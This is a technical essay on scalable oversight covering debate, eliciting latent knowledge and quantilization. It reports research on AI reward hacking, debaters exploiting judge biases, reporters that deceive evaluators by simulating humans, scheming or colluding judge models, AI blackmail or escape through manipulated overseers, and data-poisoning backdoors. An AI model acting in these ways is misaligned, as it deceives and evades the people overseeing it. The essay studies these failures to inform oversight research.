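Theorists have since worked mainly on the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the 2018 result needs an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater answers an easy question wrongly and splits the argument into smaller claims so that neither side can find the false one. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that x has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor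 x to find out which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's figure is too high or too low. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the subclaims, so Alice has no profitable bet. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard.

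Their theorem requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims and to use a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*e* of changing. For example, if two thirds of the published studies favour a drug, an appeal to the majority of studies has ρ = 4. (A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, because an error in the original had undermined the main theorem.) Under these conditions, Alice's answers at equilibrium are correct on all but a small fraction of questions. Without stability, true claims may fail, but Bob can still defeat false ones.

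Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer to each of the smallest subclaims as whatever the human oracle returns, and they build the correct answer to the whole question from those answers. This definition implicitly rules out a corrupted judge, because the human cannot be wrong within the theorem. If a clever falsehood fools the human, it counts as true, and Alice has a reason to assert it.

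Stability offers some protection against occasional human errors. If an argument has *d* levels and each human answer at the bottom is wrong with probability *e*, the definition implies that the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρᵈ*e*. With ρ = 2, ten levels and one error per million answers, this limit is about 0.1 per cent. The limit offers no protection if a person always gets a particular question wrong, because *e* is then 1 for that question and the limit is greater than 1.

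### An allowance for human error

Geoffrey Irving tried to relax the assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He imagines a machine, M, that explores every branch of an argument and asks a human the final question on each branch, much like HCH. M would take far too long to run, so debate is a shortcut to its conclusion. Elsewhere, Irving describes debate as a way to speed up the evaluation of a large computation.

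The human is an oracle H: X → ΔY. For each question in the set X, H gives a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. Debate is safe only if M(H), the result of running M with this human, is safe. M can deal with random noise by asking again. If the human is consistently wrong about something, M has to find other questions that avoid the mistake, which Irving calls a lot to ask of M.

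Hence his weaker assumption that H errs on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ, though nobody knows which ones. To make use of it, he gives Bob a new power, "Bob rejection". Bob chooses a classifier R that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate turns to a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. His allowance has a limit:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

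If Alice argues for something false and relies on the human's mistakes, Bob can mark and correct exactly those mistakes, because they fit within his allowance. A dishonest Bob can instead replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, wherever Bob puts them. The rule protects users from false claims, but some true claims will lose.

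Suppose ε is one in a million, and Alice has three lines of evidence, any two of which would prove her point. Each depends on one question to the human. If each question makes up 0.6 millionths of μ, Bob can overturn one answer but not two, so Alice wins. If each is a thousand times rarer, Bob can overturn all three and use very little of his allowance. The only questions Bob can never mark are those more common than ε, which here means questions simpler than about 20 bits. These are also the questions that security amplification would have to rely on.

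Bob cannot write down his classifier, because the list of possible questions is too long. Irving instead takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, just after Bob has seen the question under debate. When a subquestion comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject it. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff has to work out much of his strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard, and Irving is not sure how to spread that work over the debate. Irving is also less confident about what the equilibrium looks like when the debaters have limited computing power.

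### Which questions reach the judge?

Everything above depends on μ, the distribution of questions. Irving admits that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies whether μ is the natural distribution or the one that trained debaters induce.

Let μ be the natural distribution and ν the induced one. For the judge who errs on one natural question in a million, the error rate in debates is limited only by

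error rate under ν ≤ ε × max ν(x)/μ(x)

where the maximum is over all questions x. The ratio measures how much more often the debaters ask a question than people normally would, and its logarithm is Christiano's measure of the complexity of a search. If debaters ask no question more than a hundred times as often as people do, the judge is wrong at most once in 10,000 questions. If they ask some questions a million times as often, the limit is 1, and the judge may be wrong every time.

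This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose one early debate in a million happens to end on a question that the judge gets wrong, and the dishonest debater wins. Training rewards the moves that led there. If each round of training doubled the share of such debates, 20 rounds would be enough for nearly all debates to end this way. Real training would be less regular, but it pushes in this direction whenever lying wins more reliably on questions the judge gets wrong than honesty does on other questions.

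Developers can observe ν by recording what trained agents ask, but they may not know the natural distribution at all. Applying the error limit ε to ν instead would require the judge to be reliable on exactly the questions that training has selected, which change as training continues. Irving notes that the error limit remains an assumption for either distribution.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here, although its judge is an AI. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers added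 a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6.

This is a real success for debate, but it depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic's replies became much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. Designers can restrict length because they know about that bias, but Irving's ε is meant for errors that nobody has located.

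### Can anyone set ε?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε, since many important questions have no answer key. Irving suggested that designers who know μ could sometimes compare an ordinary judge with a slower team of experts. This would reveal only the mistakes that the experts do not share. Otherwise, Irving said, designers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds about the largest ε that still allows useful progress, but the human's real error rate may be higher.

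Even with an answer key, a very low error rate is hard to confirm. To be 95 per cent sure that a judge errs on fewer than one question in a million, a tester needs to see it answer about three million random questions without a mistake. At the rate Christiano estimates for human testers, ten people would need about 18 months.

Wei Dai's other objection was that Bob can use all the changes he is allowed on the answers relevant to one debate. Suppose the oracle knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The relevant answers concern a tiny fraction of all possible programs. If μ gives equal weight to all programs, Bob can overturn every relevant answer, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the snapshot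 comes after the question. Irving's reply in the thread does not address this objection.

The protocol is still safe under this objection, which shows only that true claims would fail. But most research questions are specialised, and almost any specialised question is rare among the questions people normally meet. A developer who found that Alice could never win a technical argument would be tempted to reduce ε, which would also weaken the protection.

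### What the UK AISI safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that a developer might make in future. In its scenario, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have used debate to train the agent to be honest, and they continue this training while the agent is in use.

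Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" as one of three key assumptions, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so both the humans' systematic error and the model's error in imitating them must be bounded.

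To test the humans' judgement, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. They warn that good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to fields without clear answers, that people may have biases no one has noticed, and that nobody knows how low the error needs to be. They restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect less bias there. Their main concern about the imitation is that the judge model might scheme to misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They hope to show that the judge model isn't capable of this, but leave open whether such an argument would work for a capable enough judge.

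Buhl and colleagues then assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result, and that sabotage takes several bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions per run and one in a million is bad, an average of 0.1 bad actions per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, it will practically never happen. But if the agent can save up its errors for one occasion, the same average allows ten of them in one run out of every hundred. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination, but they admit that copies of one system might manage it anyway. The sketch therefore bounds the harm from a biased judge where a few mistakes are tolerable, if someone can supply the error rate. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

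### How well do people judge?

Debate can help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Roughly half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

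Combining several judges helped further. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate added nothing. The make-up of AI panels also mattered. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time, and those in a mistaken minority adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time.

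An error rate of 42 per cent after a debate is far above one in a million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these people judged whole debates, whereas a recursive protocol would give them only a small final question. But the AI debaters were not trying to find the judges' weak points. They argued for assigned statements and had no training against these judges, so, as Carro and colleagues say, the results concern average cases, not worst cases.

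Recchia and colleagues studied people who know that an AI is usually right. They gave 192 participants difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and let them discuss each question with the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments brought no overall advantage, but improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Neither study was a full debate, but confirmation bias would be a problem in a debate too, because a judge who expects the AI to be right may not look for the flaw its opponent points out.

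Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used language models to help write debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: an early claim that frames the rest, a logical fallacy, needless jargon, or extra length. Either side could get the trick, which let the researchers separate its effect from the strength of the true case. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

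The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, and the DeepMind critic found the same weakness in its AI judge. But none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own, so this ranking may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The result is therefore an estimate for lightly selected tricks, and debaters trained against human judges would select far more heavily.

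Better debaters can also reduce some errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgements, and most of the mistakes in debates came from poor play by the honest side, such as badly chosen quotations. A stronger honest debater should cause fewer of these mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues report that when judges in the same experiments heard from a single adviser, they agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right, and so became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues cite similar evidence about training for approval, from a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback could encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

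It is less clear how far the balance holds as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. Irving thinks that most experiments since 2018 have been too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of such arguments from the results is only weak evidence that debate avoids them.

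### Bias and deliberate corruption

All of these experiments measure bias. The participants wanted to give the right answer, and in Liu's study they were paid for it, but something in the presentation misled them. Deliberate corruption is a different problem, in which a judge might take a bribe, give in to a threat, or come to share a debater's aims. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses bribery and coercion by debaters, and notes that these can work even if the debaters can't carry out their promises or threats, as long as the judge believes them.

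Irving's ε covers part of this. If a threat makes the judge answer one question wrongly, the answer counts toward ε like any other mistake. But H depends only on the question, so the model leaves out a debater who wins the judge over during one question and benefits on the next, unless a new person answers each question or the question includes everything the judge has already heard. ε also doesn't limit what a corrupted judge might do outside the debate, such as copying the AI onto another computer. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley calls for a richer theory of human error because the mistakes of manipulated people can be directed and predictable.

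The main defence against such attacks is still the 2018 proposal to keep statements short and have an opponent who can expose the attempt. Irving and colleagues add that a successful attack might be visible at first, for example if an agent suddenly starts to win whenever it speaks first. They concede that this wouldn't catch an agent whose first successful attack lets it escape. They also see a dilemma, because people are safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, but also safer if debate can correct an agent that suddenly defects. If the agents stay honest but debate can't correct a defection, the arrangement probably won't survive a large disturbance.

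In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developers also use a second copy of the AI, which cannot run code but talks to the researchers and might persuade or blackmail them. Buhl and colleagues say this copy needs its own safety argument, which they do not provide, so the sketch does not cover this risk. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes one possible safeguard, in which another AI model, the warden, watches a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned model and sends the person private warnings. The warden cannot block the other model's messages, so the person still has to decide which model to believe.

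## What does eliciting latent knowledge assume about its human labels?

People have a simpler job in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) than in debate, where a judge has to settle hard questions. In ELK, they label only cases that are easy to be sure about, and developers hope that a model trained on those labels will answer honestly about harder ones. But the labels must contain very few mistakes, because a model can score better in training by learning to repeat them.

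### A vault, a camera and two reporters

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system does it. Its core is a model, the predictor, that uses the camera's footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

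Some plans only make the diamond look safe on camera. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. The predictor must represent this trick somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted the video. The reporter is an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It might be trained on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

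Two different kinds of reporter do well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and reports that. The two agree on every easy scene, but when a plan fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. A vault with a human simulator would therefore still favour plans that fool people.

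### Why labelling errors favour the simulator

The labels come from people, so a reporter that perfectly simulates people matches the labels even where people are consistently wrong. Suppose labellers always mistake a certain reflection for the diamond. When the translator reports that the diamond is gone, training penalises it because the labellers marked the diamond as present. Random slips don't have this effect. If a labeller presses the wrong key once in a thousand scenes, neither reporter can predict when, so training penalises both equally.

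Many ELK proposals try to favour the translator by adding a penalty for some feature of dishonest reporters, such as needless complexity. Training then minimises

average loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a fraction ε of the labels is systematically wrong, and the translator's penalty is lower than the simulator's by Δ. The translator wins only if

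ε < λΔ

The right-hand side is one way to express what Christiano and colleagues call the "margin of error". If the penalty is the same for both reporters, the margin is zero, and a single systematic error is enough to make training favor the simulator. The margin can also be negative, because simulating the person may be simpler and faster than translating when the predictor's model of the world is far more complicated than the person's.

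Models don't always copy their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, although its training rewarded it for matching the weaker one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) helps explain when to expect this. In its theory, a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. One example compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest supervisor error lies outside what it can represent, and 6 when it doesn't.

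The theory covers only students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, so it applies only loosely to a large network. Still, it is discouraging for ELK. A predictor that forecasts human behavior needs a good model of people, and the reporter may be able to reuse that model. If so, human error is among the things the reporter can represent most easily.

### Why the report postpones the problem

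Christiano and colleagues say that data quality issues "take a back seat" in their report, for three reasons. First, they know of several promising ways to remove or tolerate wrong labels, and they think training's tendency to prefer one reporter over another is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle. Second, training might produce the simulator even from perfect labels, so a solution will probably need a different training method, and until someone finds it, nobody knows what kind of data it will need or what would make that data perfect. Third, a method that reliably produced the translator from perfect data would also tolerate some imperfection, and it makes sense to find out how much before worrying about the labels.

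"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that others see the labels as the core obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the best possible classifier of a set of labels will always model the person who gave them. In the report's account, he was tentatively optimistic about solving this for present-day systems but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful ones.

The margin-of-error argument is valid, since if λΔ is positive, some ε is small enough. But nobody has calculated λΔ for any method, and labellers would need to be far more accurate to meet a margin of one in a billion than a margin of one in a hundred.

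### Four remedies and a billion labels

An appendix to the report proposes four ways to deal with wrong labels. One is to penalise only confident errors. Developers generate an alternative answer and penalise the reporter only if its own is unambiguously worse, instead of rewarding it for predicting a person's exact answer. This removes a simulator's advantage from copying people's arbitrary choices of wording or emphasis. It works badly for probabilities, because a 10 per cent chance that the diamond stays is never unambiguously worse than a 90 per cent chance. Christiano and colleagues think developers can get round this by drawing many samples from the model.

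Another approach is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. Labellers may then decline to judge many scenes, which is acceptable if they are still confident about enough of the others. The critic's task looks fairly easy for a system that can already predict what will happen and what people will think.

*Better data efficiency* would also help. A reporter that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But some shortcuts, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, could favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also expect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data, because ELK is hardest when translation is complicated.

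The last remedy is to re-examine influential outliers. If a handful of labels determines which reporter training produces, developers may be able to find those labels with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example were given more weight. They can then discard these labels or check them more carefully than they could check the whole dataset.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a target error rate of about 10⁻⁹ for a developer who wants a billion labels without a mistake. Taken literally, that rate is too high, because a billion labels would contain one error on average and the chance of none would be about 37 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of none would require a rate of about one in 20 billion.

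Our one-in-a-million source falls far short of either figure, since it would give 1,000 wrong labels in a billion, all of them systematic. In 10,000 labels, the expected number of errors is 0.01, so there is a 99 per cent chance that every label is right. Data efficiency therefore matters more than a modest improvement in the labeller. Another option is to keep a label only if two people with unrelated blind spots agree on it, which would lower the expected number of errors in a billion labels to 0.001.

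### Errors that somebody has placed

These figures assume that the scenes come up at random. Theories of machine learning treat random and malicious errors very differently. According to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020), a learner with enough data can cope with random label flips at any rate below one half. If an adversary can replace whole examples, the limit is far lower. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about one kind of question, which makes up a fraction *t* of the total. The adversary replaces a fraction η of the examples with this question and the wrong label. The learner then sees the right label at a rate of (1 − η)*t* and the wrong one at a rate of η, and cannot tell the rules apart once the two are equal:

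(1 − η)*t* = η, so η = *t*/(1 + *t*)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives this argument as the proof of a theorem by Kearns and Li. A learner can reach an error rate of one in a million only if the rate of malicious examples stays below a limit slightly under one in a million. Our source fails slightly too often to meet that limit if an adversary controls its failures. The theorem also covers only questions like those in training, but a reporter has to answer harder ones.

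More data may not dilute planted errors either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack on a language model depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. The number needed was small and stayed almost the same as models and datasets grew. These attacks trained models to respond to a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than simulating a labeller. But the result suggests that a margin stated as a share of the data could mislead, since a reporter might translate honestly almost everywhere and still copy people's errors on a few kinds of scene.

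Of the four remedies, penalising only confident errors offers little protection against errors of this sort, because an adversary would look for scenes that make people confidently wrong. A smaller dataset helps only if its scenes are a fair sample, and they may not be, even without an outside adversary, because the vault's own planner searches for plans that look good to people. Christiano and colleagues mention that developers may have to train the predictor on increasingly sophisticated plans. If people also labelled the resulting scenes, the planner's search would bring up their blind spots much more often than once in a million.

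The case for checking outliers rests on evidence about ordinary mistakes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that mislabelled examples often stand out because a model has to adjust specifically to fit them, while the rest of the data supports correct ones. A thousand errors of the same kind would support one another, so they may not stand out. An attacker can also "optimize away" the features that a detector relies on (*TraceGuard*, 2026). *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that targeted attacks leave no trace in the data's overall distribution, and advises defenders to identify and protect the cases that are easiest to attack.

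Christiano and colleagues similarly propose taking a few scenes on which the translator and the simulator disagree, and looking for the labels that most affect the answers there. This is better than a general search for oddities, but developers have to find such scenes first.

The critic is the most promising of the four because it gives the labeller new information, but it also creates a new way to manipulate the labeller. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything. A hostile critic could then control which labels are kept by raising doubts about only the scenes that count against the simulator. Christiano and colleagues hope to prevent this with a technique like iterated amplification or debate, but ELK would then also depend on what those proposals assume about their humans.

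### People whom the future might manipulate

Even a perfectly honest reporter would not tell an AI system which futures are good. Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow" elicitation, which means answering unambiguous questions that people already understand, such as whether the people on camera are living normally or are actors trained to look happy. They leave the question of which futures are good to wiser people later on, and sketch a way for an AI to act on those people's views before they exist.

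In the sketch, a person today considers many possible versions of themselves tomorrow, asks the reporter what has happened to each, and picks the one they would most trust to decide. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on down a long chain. The AI predicts all these choices and takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

This approach relies heavily on the person at the start of the chain. Christiano and colleagues assume that everyone in the chain is "basically reasonable" and can reason about the situation at least as well as their report does. They accept that small errors could add up and send the chain off course, but say that people already run this risk whenever a daily choice affects who they become. If each daily handover had a one-in-a-million chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of a failure within a century would be about 3.6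 per cent.

Narrow elicitation also doesn't detect subtle manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips might show someone a ten-second advertisement that leads them, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The reporter can't flag this, because to the person the advertisement's effect is indistinguishable from chance. The proposed defence relies on such effects being rare unless somebody selects for them. The person could have seen many other advertisements and had no reason to prefer this one. If only one in a million would have made them love paperclips, averaging over all the versions of the person who saw different advertisements gives the version who loves paperclips a weight of one millionth.

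This answers adversarial search, because comparing the option the marketer chose with the ones they rejected can expose the manipulation. But the AI must say what would have happened under each rejected option, which may go beyond ELK. Christiano and colleagues call the idea plausible but far from certain. It also works only on future manipulation. If today's person has already seen the advertisement, so have all their future versions, and averaging over those versions does not remove its influence.

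The AI itself might find it easier to make future people content than to serve them well. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who evaluates a future from the people living in it. People in one possible future judge another by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen there, so nobody's opinion of their own world counts toward its score. Christiano and colleagues think this can probably work, although the evaluator may want different things from anyone in the future being judged. These defences use a mechanism to limit manipulation but don't put a number on that limit, and they still need a sound evaluator somewhere.

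The report treats slow derangement differently. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a certain composition, and other mixtures gradually unhinge them without any outside observer noticing. Most mixtures are bad, so averaging over them here would make madness look like the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people in conditions close to those they are adapted to. They regard this as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than "a problem with alignment per se", and they expect slow and cautious steps to be enough because there is no intelligent opponent. Excluding the problem in this way is hardest to justify where an AI chooses the conditions, because a system that searches for plans people will approve of could come across such an environment without anyone intending harm.

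### Perfect labels are not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It models the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which some variables are decisions and one is the score that training rewards. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it. In the vault example, the diamond's true position is latent because the developers can observe only the video.

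An agent, in their definition, has a policy for every shift in the probabilities of its environment. It is "robustly capable" if each policy earns the highest possible expected score. A training strategy consists of a way of gathering data, an algorithm that turns the data into a trained agent, and a score that depends only on what the developers can observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An agent that instead gives the answer its evaluator would believe is called an "evaluation simulator", a broader term than "human simulator".

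Let Y be the truth and E the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given everything the agent observes,

the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The agent scores 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict, E, and 0 otherwise, so its best answer is the most probable verdict. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that a robustly capable agent must have an accurate model of its environment, so with enough information it believes the truth but gives a different answer.

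The definition separates random from systematic errors. If a labeller misjudges a scene at random 1 per cent of the time, the most probable label is still the true one, so honest answers score best. Our one-in-a-million source is always wrong about certain scenes. An agent can learn these mistakes, and an optimal agent must answer dishonestly about those scenes, even though honesty there would lower its score by only a millionth. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, which rules out even that loss, so it doesn't refute the hope of Christiano and colleagues that a good training method would produce an agent that stays honest despite such a small loss.

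A second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. On the training data, a goal that rewards saying what is true and a goal that rewards agreeing with the evaluator have the same optimal policies, so scores cannot be used to distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore optimal in training, but it gives false answers wherever the evaluator would be fooled. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this one. So no strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty.

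The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. It rules out certainty but gives no probability that training will produce the simulator, and it would not apply to a strategy known to favor honest agents. Most of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier. Developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts that Christiano and colleagues consider central, and the evaluator always gives an honest best guess based on a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call this last assumption overly optimistic. It excludes a corrupted evaluator, but the proof about learnable mistakes uses only the reward for matching the evaluator's verdict, so it would also apply to an evaluator who took bribes in a predictable way.

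The perfect-feedback theorem supports the decision to put labels second. All four remedies aim at clean data, and the theorem shows that clean data would not be enough. Christiano and Xu worked on the 2021 report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's call for ideas, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, had already suggested that better data alone probably couldn't solve ELK, and asked for training methods that depend on a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

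The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* cover 197 entries. Many proposed that AI assistants help people label harder scenes, but training on those labels could produce a model that simulates people with assistants. Others proposed using labels from a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping that the model would extend the series to the truth, but it might instead learn to imitate a later judge who still misses certain kinds of tampering. Telling the model which judge gave each label would prevent it from imitating only that judge, because it would also have to copy the earlier judges' mistakes. But it could then learn to imitate whichever judge it is told about, and might behave badly when asked to answer as a judge more careful than any in its training data.

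The theorem about learnable mistakes limits how long developers can postpone the labels. A method that inspects the model's internals still has to outweigh what the simulator gains by copying human errors, so its λΔ has to exceed the labellers' systematic error rate. Until someone has such a method and can measure its margin, nobody can say whether a standard of one error in a billion is too strict or too lenient.

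## What happens to quantilization when its base distribution contains malign actions?

Quantilization needs much less from its human source than ELK does, since ELK's labels have to be almost free of systematic mistakes. Quantilization starts from the whole range of things a person might do, some of which may be terrible, and limits how much more often an AI system does the terrible ones than the person would.

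### The definition and its guarantee

A *q*-quantilizer chooses an action using a base distribution γ and a utility function U. The base distribution gives each action *a* a probability γ(*a*), such as how likely a person would be to take it, and U estimates how useful each action would be. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to *q*, and samples one of them in proportion to γ. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, which takes the possible action with the highest estimated utility.

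Taylor proposed quantilization because maximisers exploit whatever the utility function leaves out. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If human traders hardly ever do the things that cause crashes, a quantilizer will rarely do them either.

The proof is short. A quantilizer drops everything below the top fraction *q* and divides the remaining probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to one. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) The probability Q(*a*) that it takes any given action therefore satisfies

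Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of its base distribution causes at most 1/*q* times the base's expected harm. If it picks from the top tenth, it is at most ten times as harmful, on average, as the people it imitates.

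The proof holds for any *c*. Developers don't need to know which actions are malign, who put them there or how clever that person was, as long as the base does little harm on average. Security amplification, by contrast, relies on a guess about how hard attacks are to find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it.

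Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a strategy gave some action more probability than γ(*a*)/*q*, a cost that falls only on that action would break the guarantee. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

The guarantee assumes that harm is never negative, so a base that looks safe because its benefits offset its harms is not safe to quantilize. Suppose one base action in a million loses a million pounds, another, equally likely, gains a million, and U counts neither. The base breaks even, but a quantilizer with *q* = 10⁻³ might keep the first action and drop the second, losing £1,000 per decision on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the effects missing from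 U can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base keeps a guarantee.

### One malign action in a million

Let the malign actions make up one millionth of the base distribution, and let *q* = 10⁻³. If all of them rank in the top thousandth, the chance of taking one is 10⁻⁶/10⁻³, or one in a thousand per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one malign action is

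1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Someone who sampled 1,000 actions straight from the base would have a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing at least one malign action. If each malign action costs £1 million, the average loss rises from £1 per decision to £1,000.

| *q* | Selection | Highest chance of a malign action, per decision | Over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
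| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
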